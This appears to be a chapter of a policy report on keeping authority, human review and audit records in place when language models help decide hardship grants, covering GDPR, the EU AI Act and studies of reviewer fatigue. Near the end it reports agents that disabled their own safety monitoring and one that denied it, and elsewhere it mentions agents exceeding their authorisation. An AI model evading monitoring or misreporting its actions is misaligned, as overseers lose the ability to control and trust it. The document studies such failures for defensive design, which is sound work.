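Under a stronger rule, a model may advise in any layer, but its approval alone never releases an action. The deterministic gate at the enforcement point requires a valid authorisation, whichever model sends the request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* similarly describes a gate that returns the same decision for the same action and policy, whichever model proposed the action. Agents that collude have less to gain under this rule, though the paper did not test collusion.

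Models can still be useful reviewers under this rule, because a model's objection can hold the payment. For a hardship grant, however, the objection should send the case to an officer and never be treated as a refusal, because a mistaken objection could otherwise deny the grant to someone entitled to it.

The rule is easy to break by accident. An award of 250 needs no officer's signature. Suppose the applicant gets the higher income limit because a model classified a letter as proof of a registered disability. The policy engine then authorises the payment correctly, but the model's output has in effect released the money. The office can find such cases by listing everything that must be true before a payment goes out and marking each item that is supported only by a model's output. Here that item is the disability registration, so the office needs an exact match in the register or an officer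 who has read the letter.

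## Which decisions must stay with a person or an institution?

The applicant's award of 400 needs an officer's signature because it is above 300. The rules would require that signature even if the system had never made a mistake. Being able to reach the right answer does not give the system the authority to make it binding, just as a retired judge who could predict every verdict correctly still could not sentence anyone.

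Authority comes from a mandate with a recorded scope. In the grant office, the policy engine has a mandate for awards of up to 300, and the officer has one for larger awards. Only the institution that issues the rules can waive a limit. The language model has no mandate, even if it reads bank statements accurately.

Canale treats ability and authority as separate conditions for handing a review over to software. The system must have access to the facts, produce output of the required quality, and act within a valid mandate. An approval that exceeds the reviewer's mandate counts as a failed review, even if the project is good. Canale adds that a properly authorised result doesn't prove that the model respected its limits, because enforcement software may have blocked an earlier attempt to exceed them.

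Engineers who run cloud computing services make a similar distinction. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which language models help decide where services run and how to repair them. In most designs, the model interprets requests and proposes actions, while other components check that an action is feasible, authorise it and carry it out. Designs that let the model make repairs on its own restrict the actions and resources available to it. The case for separating these roles is presumably stronger when the decision concerns a person, who, unlike a server, may have a right of appeal.

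If the system makes fewer mistakes than the officers do, waiting for an officer's signature delays payments and may add errors, which harms applicants. That is a good argument for giving the system a wider mandate, but somebody still has to grant it and decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable and who pays for wrong awards. Applicants and taxpayers can question, sue, dismiss or vote out a person or public body for that choice, which they cannot do to a program.

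### Five acts that need an accountable holder

| Act | Grant case | Who holds the authority | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt or change a rule | Raise the savings limit from 15,000 to 16,000 | The institution that issues the rules | Draft the clause; estimate how many applicants it affects |
| Grant an exception | Waive the limit for someone with savings of 16,001 | The institution | Flag the case as unusual; collect the evidence |
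| Exercise discretion | Decide whether a case is one of "exceptional hardship" | An officer, if the rules leave the question to one | Set out the evidence on both sides |
| Accept a risk that nobody can undo | Pay 400 that the applicant will spend at once | An officer, up to a limit that the institution sets | List what remains unverified |
| Hear an appeal | Reconsider a refusal | Someone who did not make the first decision and can reverse it | Assemble the file; find similar cases |

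Rules can change by accident. If a developer edits the prompt so that the model accepts recently expired disability registrations, more people get the higher limit, even though the institution hasn't approved the change. Any edit that changes who gets the grant needs the same approval as a new clause.

An officer exercises discretion when the rules leave a question open, such as what counts as "exceptional hardship". An exception departs from a rule that leaves no question open. If the grant rules have no hardship clause, an applicant with savings of 16,001 does not qualify for the higher limit, and an officer who pays anyway has overridden the institution's rule. The institution can waive the limit because it set it and can treat other people in the same position the same way. If it repeatedly waives the limit for the same reason, such as a wheelchair, it should probably change the rule.

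An institution that values consistency above individual judgement can write guidelines, which applicants can read and challenge. Leaving discretion to a model might also make decisions more consistent, since two officers may judge the same hardship differently, but applicants would then in effect be subject to a rule that nobody had adopted.

The office may never recover a wrong payment, and a wrong refusal can be even harder to undo. An applicant who lost a flat in April does not get it back when the office pays them 400 in June. Error rates can inform the choice of how much risk to accept, but knowing that 2% of refusals are wrong does not settle whether that rate is acceptable.

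An appeal that only reruns the same engine on the same facts will end in the same refusal. The person who hears an appeal needs the power to correct a fact, such as a misread savings figure, and a way to refer the case to the institution if the complaint is about the rule itself.

### One case or every case

An officer who signs the award of 400 decides one case after examining the applicant's file. An institution that adopts the rule "pay awards of up to 300 automatically" examines the rule and decides every case it covers, including thousands that nobody will look at. Both the officer and the institution are accountable for what they decide.

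The main argument for deciding case by case is that an officer can notice what the rule leaves out, such as the purpose of someone's savings. The applicant can also talk to a person who has the power to respond, and one officer's mistake usually affects only one applicant. The drawback is time. At ten minutes each, 10,000 applications take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for one officer, and applicants have to wait. Deciding this way also assumes that officers keep reading the files carefully, which is an empirical question.

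When people set the rule and the engine applies it, identical cases are treated identically, and people can argue about the rule before it affects anyone. But if a faulty clause makes the engine wrongly pay 1,000 awards of 250, the office loses 250,000, even though every payment was below the threshold for a signature. The engine's mandate therefore needs a limit on total payments, for example per week, as well as on each award.

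Approving a rule in advance also requires that the rule stay fixed, as a numbered version of the rule code does. If a provider can change a language model without notice, an officer may reasonably sign for one of the model's outputs today without being willing to vouch for all its future ones.

The scope of the mandate should be clear before a trial starts. Canale says the declared range of cases has to include difficult cases, cases with missing evidence and legitimate refusals. If the office drops the hard cases after seeing the system fail on them, it has automated a different, narrower task. That task may still be worth automating, but the office has to report which cases it left out.

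A reasonable division for the grant is to pay small, clear awards under a rule, have officers decide large awards and cases that require judgement, and leave decisions on waivers to the institution.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

An organisation can also move from one arrangement to the other in stages. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

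| Patients | What the physician does | Standing of the system's prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | A candidate until the physician approves it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Takes effect first; the physician can only correct it later |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Takes effect, usually without any individual review |

The system's authority changes between the 100th patient and the 101st, though its skill at treating acne may stay the same. In the first stage, a physician has authority over each case. By the third stage, the system prescribes under a general permission, and the physician reviews samples to test whether that permission is still justified. The short list limits the damage at every stage, much as a fixed list of actions does at an enforcement point.

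Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal continues a treatment the patient already receives, so it needs less authority than a first prescription. That may explain why the list for renewals is much longer.

The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit is about 0.6%, or 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients. Both figures assume that the physicians catch every serious error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. These limits are easier to accept for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, than for a drug that can do lasting harm within days.

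A grant office could copy the scheme for awards of up to 300. Officers would sign the decisions in the first 100 cases, review the next 400 after payment, and then check a sample every week. The office should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion. It should also restart the count whenever the model changes, because the first 500 cases are evidence only about the model that handled them. In the European Union, the office would also need a legal basis for the second and third stages, in which decisions take effect before anyone has looked at them.

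### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made without human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. These conditions don't depend on the type of software, so the article covers decisions made by a deterministic policy engine as well as those made by a language model.

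This exposes a gap in the grant rules. They require a signature on large awards, to protect the budget, but not on refusals, which cost the office nothing. Refusing a social benefit is one of Rijo's examples of a legal effect. If a refusal goes from the policy engine into a letter without human review, it is a solely automated decision, even if every figure in it is correct.

Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public grant involves no contract, and someone who needs the money has little freedom to refuse consent. The office would therefore need a law that authorises automated decisions and lays down safeguards for applicants. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point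 of view and contest the decision.

The rules are stricter for disability registration because it is health data. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards.

A decision can still fall under the article when an officer is involved. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". If an officer signs every refusal without reading it, the article still applies to those refusals.

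The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score for each person's likelihood of repaying a loan, had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. Under that reading, a rejected borrower could face a bank that cannot explain the score and an agency that denies having decided anything.

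Under the judgment, an outside company that sells a fraud score to a grant office may be making an automated decision covered by Article 22 if officers almost always refuse applicants with a high score, even though the office issues the refusals. The table in the office's manual showing who may do what would not change that, because the Court looked at the role the score plays in practice.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that organisations must also explain to applicants the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must put that claim before the competent authority or court.

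In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros over drivers' accounts that its software had deactivated between 2018 and 2022 (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Review after the event would not meet that standard. Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

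### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Beyond Simplification*, by the campaign group EDRi, describes two main changes. The article would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

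The argument for the second change is reasonable. A person could in principle make almost any decision about a contract, so under a strict reading of "necessary" almost no automated decision would qualify on that ground. EDRi objects that the change would give companies much more freedom, and that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and access to services. Neither argument affects the hardship grant much, because the office cannot rely on a contract.

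The member states have moved away from the first change. An early draft of their position left out the amendment to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's later draft, *Digital Omnibus* (21 May 2026), amends the article again but keeps it as a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions.

None of this is law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The member states and Parliament then have to negotiate a common text with the Commission, and any line can still change. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 applies.

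### California and the United Kingdom

California, by contrast, generally lets businesses automate significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care if they give notice and let people opt out. In some cases, a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. These requirements come from the state privacy regulator's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", which apply when businesses use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement. According to Rijo, the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

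The rules also define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules bind businesses, so a public grant office would fall outside them, but the definition would be useful to any office.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has also loosened its version. Since February 2026 it has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except when they involve special categories of data, such as health data.

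### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 is about individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help make them, with extra duties for uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include hiring tools and some tools that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring. The Act's list also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the grant office's language model would very probably be covered. A policy engine that only executes rules written by people would probably not count as an AI system on its own.

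Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
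- interrupt the system safely

The organisation that uses the system has a matching duty under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An officer who can see that a refusal is wrong but cannot stop the letter would not meet this requirement.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, an institution could comply by supervising a system that decides many cases under an approved rule. The grant office would still have to satisfy Article 22 for each automated refusal.

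The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed them. Those for most listed uses, including benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), is that technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

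For the next year, the grant office has no duty under Article 14 to give its officers the power to override the model, but it already needs a legal basis for every refusal that no officer has properly considered.

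## Does human approval work as a check?

The officer's signature on the award of 400 can stop a wrong payment only if the officer would refuse to sign when something is wrong. That requires four conditions.

| What the officer needs | Grant case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten minutes to read the file | The officer signs on the strength of the summary |
| The relevant evidence | The payslip, the bank statement and the register entry themselves | The officer can't see that the registration has expired |
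| Competence to disagree | Knowing which registrations count for this grant | The officer notices an odd entry but assumes the system is right |
| Power to refuse | Authority to stop the payment, without a penalty for using it | The officer has doubts and signs anyway |

The legal requirement for meaningful human involvement is much the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval. An officer with a daily target for signed awards would not meet that condition.

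### How often do reviewers catch a dangerous action?

The most direct test of human approval is to give reviewers something they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment with the company's programming agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

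An automated check based on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Adding human review after the automated check would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, whereas an officer who signs off on public spending may read more carefully. The decline within a session is more informative than the low starting point, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

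Other reviewers have done much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked about 60% of the seven. The prompts were few and in plain language. Because the two studies' catch rates are so far apart, a grant office can't use either figure and has to measure its own.

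Failures of review also contribute to real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and counted failures of user review among the causes in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Public reports can't show how often review prevented harm, because prevented accidents are rarely reported.

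### Habituation or justified trust?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers become more lenient with experience. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviews, ordered by the reviewer's experience, to 42.4% in the last tenth. Between the earlier and later halves of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

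The code changes had not become smaller, so easier reviews are an unlikely explanation. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. In a statistical model, each reviewer's experience explained the rise in approval of AI-written changes, and the calendar date explained almost none of it. But a reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the model separates the two effects less well than it appears to.

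Three explanations remain:

- **Justified trust:** reviewers learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good.
- **Workload:** reviewers were clearing a backlog. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.
- **Habituation:** reviewers stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, because comments per review fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. But good code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so justified trust would produce the same pattern. They had no measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. The study is good evidence that approval rose, but it doesn't show whether the later approvals were less deserved.

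Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offer some support for the idea that users' trust in an agent can be justified. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. This can work for code, which a programmer can often restore, but an officer who interrupts after a payment has gone out is too late to stop it.

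Some people approve actions partly out of habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A system that learns permissions from past approvals could therefore give an agent more freedom because its user was tired.

### When the advice is wrong

A reviewer can read the file and still accept the system's error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

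The citations affected how physicians responded to both good and bad advice. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, an evidence pointer could have the same effect in the grant office, where a genuine but expired register entry might persuade an officer to accept a claim they would otherwise have questioned.

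Experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to a real product. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure appeared to increase the influence of the AI's answer.

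Judges seem to defer less. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which judges frequently overrode the algorithm. Overruling the algorithm did not always improve decisions. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm and others did worse.

Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

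Deference seen in an experiment doesn't always appear in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could not distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did on the rare occasions when the chatbot was wrong.

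### How many cases can one officer examine?

Each case sent to an officer takes attention from the others, so sending more cases can make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With C set to 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent.

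Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed decline, not from observing people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect reliability assumed in the model.

We need fewer assumptions to estimate how many files an officer can review. Suppose an officer has six hours a day to read files and needs ten minutes for each. The officer can then examine 36 files a day. Ten minutes is plausible because physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues took about nine minutes per written case.

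Suppose also that 100 applications arrive each day and software gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. Turan's software sent 88% of harmless actions to a person when the threshold was 10, and 26% when it was 35. The table applies those shares to all 100 applications.

| | Threshold 10 | Threshold 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Files sent to the officer | 88 | 26 |
| Time needed at ten minutes each | 14 hours 40 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
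| Time available per file in six hours | About 4 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Daily applications that one officer can cover properly | About 40 | About 138 |

At the lower threshold, the officer either leaves 52 files unread or gives each file less than half the time it needs. The higher threshold keeps some wrong awards from reaching the officer. Suppose the officer receives 80% of wrong awards and, with enough time for each file, catches 80% of those. The office then catches 64% of wrong awards. If the lower threshold sends the officer every wrong award, it does better only if the officer can catch more than 64% of them at four minutes per file.

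### Choosing what to escalate

Using a risk score also means assuming that people agree on what is risky. Turan had three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, classify 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect). This is a poor estimate of how much people would agree, because the reviewers were models and Turan chose mostly difficult actions.

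The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so the disagreement was mainly about how much risk to accept. In the grant office, the institution should decide that in a written rule. The rule could send an officer every award above 300, every file in which two sources conflict, and every award that depends on a model's reading of a document.

Agent suppliers are also moving towards fewer escalations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, and Perplexity and Anthropic both describe approval fatigue as a core weakness. Automated filters also make mistakes. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had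 exceeded its authorisation.

People do not necessarily read prompts more closely when there are fewer of them. A second group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, yet the share of unrequested activity this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who decided on everything. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and when the system asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

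A third group saw only the ten actions that a model had selected and blocked 54%, slightly less than the 60% blocked by those who saw all 18. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so Yan could not have seen much relief from fatigue. The results suggest that a rule saves attention without losing protection only if it settles the easy cases and sends the right ones to a person, whereas "ask me each time" leaves every case to the person.

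### Showing the effect of an action

An approval prompt usually describes the next step, which can look harmless even when its result is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the file contains the raw invoices.

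They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
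| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. The benefit of the last step is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the harmful actions. With the short description, each review took 16 seconds, so an officer working at that rate could sign more than 1,300 awards in six hours.

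For the grant office, "Pay award, case 318" is a poor approval prompt. A better one would state that signing sends 400 to an account somebody changed yesterday, and would link to the change. Software should write that sentence from the payment order and the case file, because the model that proposed the payment might leave the change out.

Zhong and colleagues' file system lets people review a command's effects after it has run but before they become permanent. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area and shows which files the agent has added, altered or deleted. In 112 routine tasks, an agent needed 0.4 user responses per task with this system and 0.9 without it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and the system held the changes from the other three for review. A program stood in for the user, so the tests don't show whether a person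 would have spotted the damage in those three. The payment system could similarly hold a day's awards in a batch until an officer has seen the list.

### Planted errors, first answers and silence

An office can test whether its officers are still checking by planting errors. It can add a file with an expired registration to the day's work, make sure the payment system cannot pay it, and record whether the officer signs. A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one officer's catch rate. An officer who catches 17 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Anthropic's experiment used a planted error to measure attention, but did not test whether regular planting keeps people attentive. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but their study did not test these remedies either.

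Having the officer decide before seeing the model's answer has more research behind it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model contradicted it with a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

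Answering before seeing the model's answer also takes up most of the time the model was meant to save. The office could reserve this step for questions of judgement, such as "exceptional hardship", and for a random sample of other files. The first answers would show how often the model changes an officer's mind, and whether those changes improve the decision.

Finally, the system needs a rule for when nobody responds. If silence counts as approval, an overloaded officer approves every request they don't get to. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built denies access when a request times out. Claude Code's automated check hands over to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the program if nobody is available. Neither team measured how much legitimate work these defaults delay.

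If an officer in the grant office doesn't answer an approval request, the system should hold the payment but not refuse the claim. After a fixed time, say two working days, it should pass the file to another officer, because the applicant may need the 400 for this month's rent.

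## What must the audit record contain, and who may write it?

If no officer notices an error, the applicant can still appeal. The tribunal was not present when the office decided, and it has no reason to take the office's word for what happened. It needs a record from which it can reconstruct the decision and find the step that went wrong.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that doesn't suit the customer's income. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version was running that day, which prompt and settings it used, who approved the release and whether anyone had made an emergency fix since. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across developers' tools, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues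 therefore put approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, in the same record as the technical events.

### The record of a refusal

In the earlier example of an outdated rule, the savings limit rose from 15,000 to 16,000 at the start of the year, but retrieval returned the old edition. Suppose the applicant with savings of 15,400 applied for April and was refused. The table lists what each layer should leave in the record and what the tribunal would find there.

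| Layer | What the record must contain | The refused application |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The query, filters and permissions; each source returned, with its version and dates of validity; searches that found nothing | Grant rules, edition 7, valid until 31 December; date filter: none |
| Generation | Model and version; prompt version and exact input; settings; the full output, including rejected attempts | "Savings 15,400, bank statement, page 2" |
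| Validation | Validator version; the result of each check; anything left unchecked | All figures match; payslip not checked with employer |
| Policy | Rule version; facts received; the verdict and the clauses behind it | Edition 7; refusal, because savings exceed 15,000 and income exceeds 2,000 |
| Execution | Approver and mandate; what the approver saw; the authorisation, action and receipt | No approver; refusal letter sent 14 April |
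| Audit | Time and position of each entry; who has read or exported the record | Nine entries, exported once, for the tribunal |

The tribunal can see that the office decided an award for April under an edition that expired in December. It can run the policy engine on the same facts with edition 8, which returns an award of 400 that requires a signature. The entry "date filter: none" shows that the fault was in the search, so the office knows what to repair. The office can also list every other case decided under edition 7 since 1 January. Because the record names no approver, the tribunal can ask whether the refusal was lawful under Article 22 of the GDPR.

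The dates of validity and the filter setting are easy to leave out. The tribunal needs the dates because "edition 7" alone doesn't show when that edition applied. If the filter setting were missing, the tribunal would know that the rule was wrong but not why the system had used it.

The review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) adds three items to the usual list: the state of any preprocessing, the model's confidence estimate and the rule that turned the model's output into an action. Preprocessing matters for a scanned payslip because the software that converts the image into text may have misread a digit before the model saw it.

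### Entities, activities and agents

A list of entries doesn't show which source led to which conclusion. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for such links. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its reliability.

PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as the bank statement, edition 7 or the refusal letter. An activity is something that happens over time, such as the search or the evaluation of the rules. An agent is anyone or anything with some responsibility for an activity. Fixed relations connect them. For example, the evaluation *used* edition 7, and the verdict *was generated by* the evaluation.

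*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the model with the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the links from the article to the chart, then to the two steps that produced it and the government data behind them. She also finds the name of the person who carried out both steps and the company he worked for.

Two features of PROV suit the grant case particularly well. PROV treats each revision of a document as a new entity, so editions 7 and 8 of the grant rules remain separate in the record. It also allows software to be an agent and can state on whose behalf the software acted. The record can therefore link the policy engine to the grants office, which is responsible for the verdict.

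*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to prompts, model calls, responses and the tools an agent runs. The paper applies it to a metal 3D printer, where a language model chooses the settings for each layer and one bad choice can affect all the layers above it. The recorded links let an engineer trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and data behind it, or a wrong value forward to everything it influenced. The evaluation is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often engineers find the fault. Moghaddam uses the same standard to record the origin of each node in an argument graph.

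### How chained hashes reveal alterations

The office keeps the record and might not want the tribunal to see all of it. Suppose that after the appeal arrives, somebody changes "edition 7" to "edition 8" and the savings figure to 16,400, so that the refusal looks correct.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

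hₙ = H(n, entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and n is the entry's position. If someone alters entry 5, its code changes and no longer matches the code stored in entry 6. Anyone can find the break by recomputing the chain.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small program library that works this way. It detected all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings of entries. This result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly shows that the program has no obvious bugs. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model call.

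The chain alone doesn't protect against someone who controls the storage, because that person can alter an entry and recompute every code after it. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds. Someone could also delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

The remedy is to give the latest code to an outsider regularly. If the grants office sends it to the tribunal every evening, the office can't rewrite an earlier day's records without producing a code that differs from the tribunal's copy. Nakrani leaves this step to future work, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest an independent timestamping service or a ledger run by a neutral party.

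Hashes can also keep personal data out of the record. The entry can hold the bank statement's hash instead of the statement itself, and the tribunal can later use the hash to confirm that it has the same file. But nobody can recover a document from its hash, so the office still has to keep the statement elsewhere.

### Who may write?

A component must not write, edit or switch off its own record. If the model logged its own work and wrongly logged that it had read the whole bank statement, the error would enter the record as fact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied doing so.

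Separate software should instead record each message as it passes between layers. The model supplies the text of its answer, but this software writes the entry and adds the time, the model version and the input. Souza and colleagues do something similar with a wrapper around each model call. Such a wrapper is reliable only if the agent has no other way to call the model and can't change the wrapper's code.

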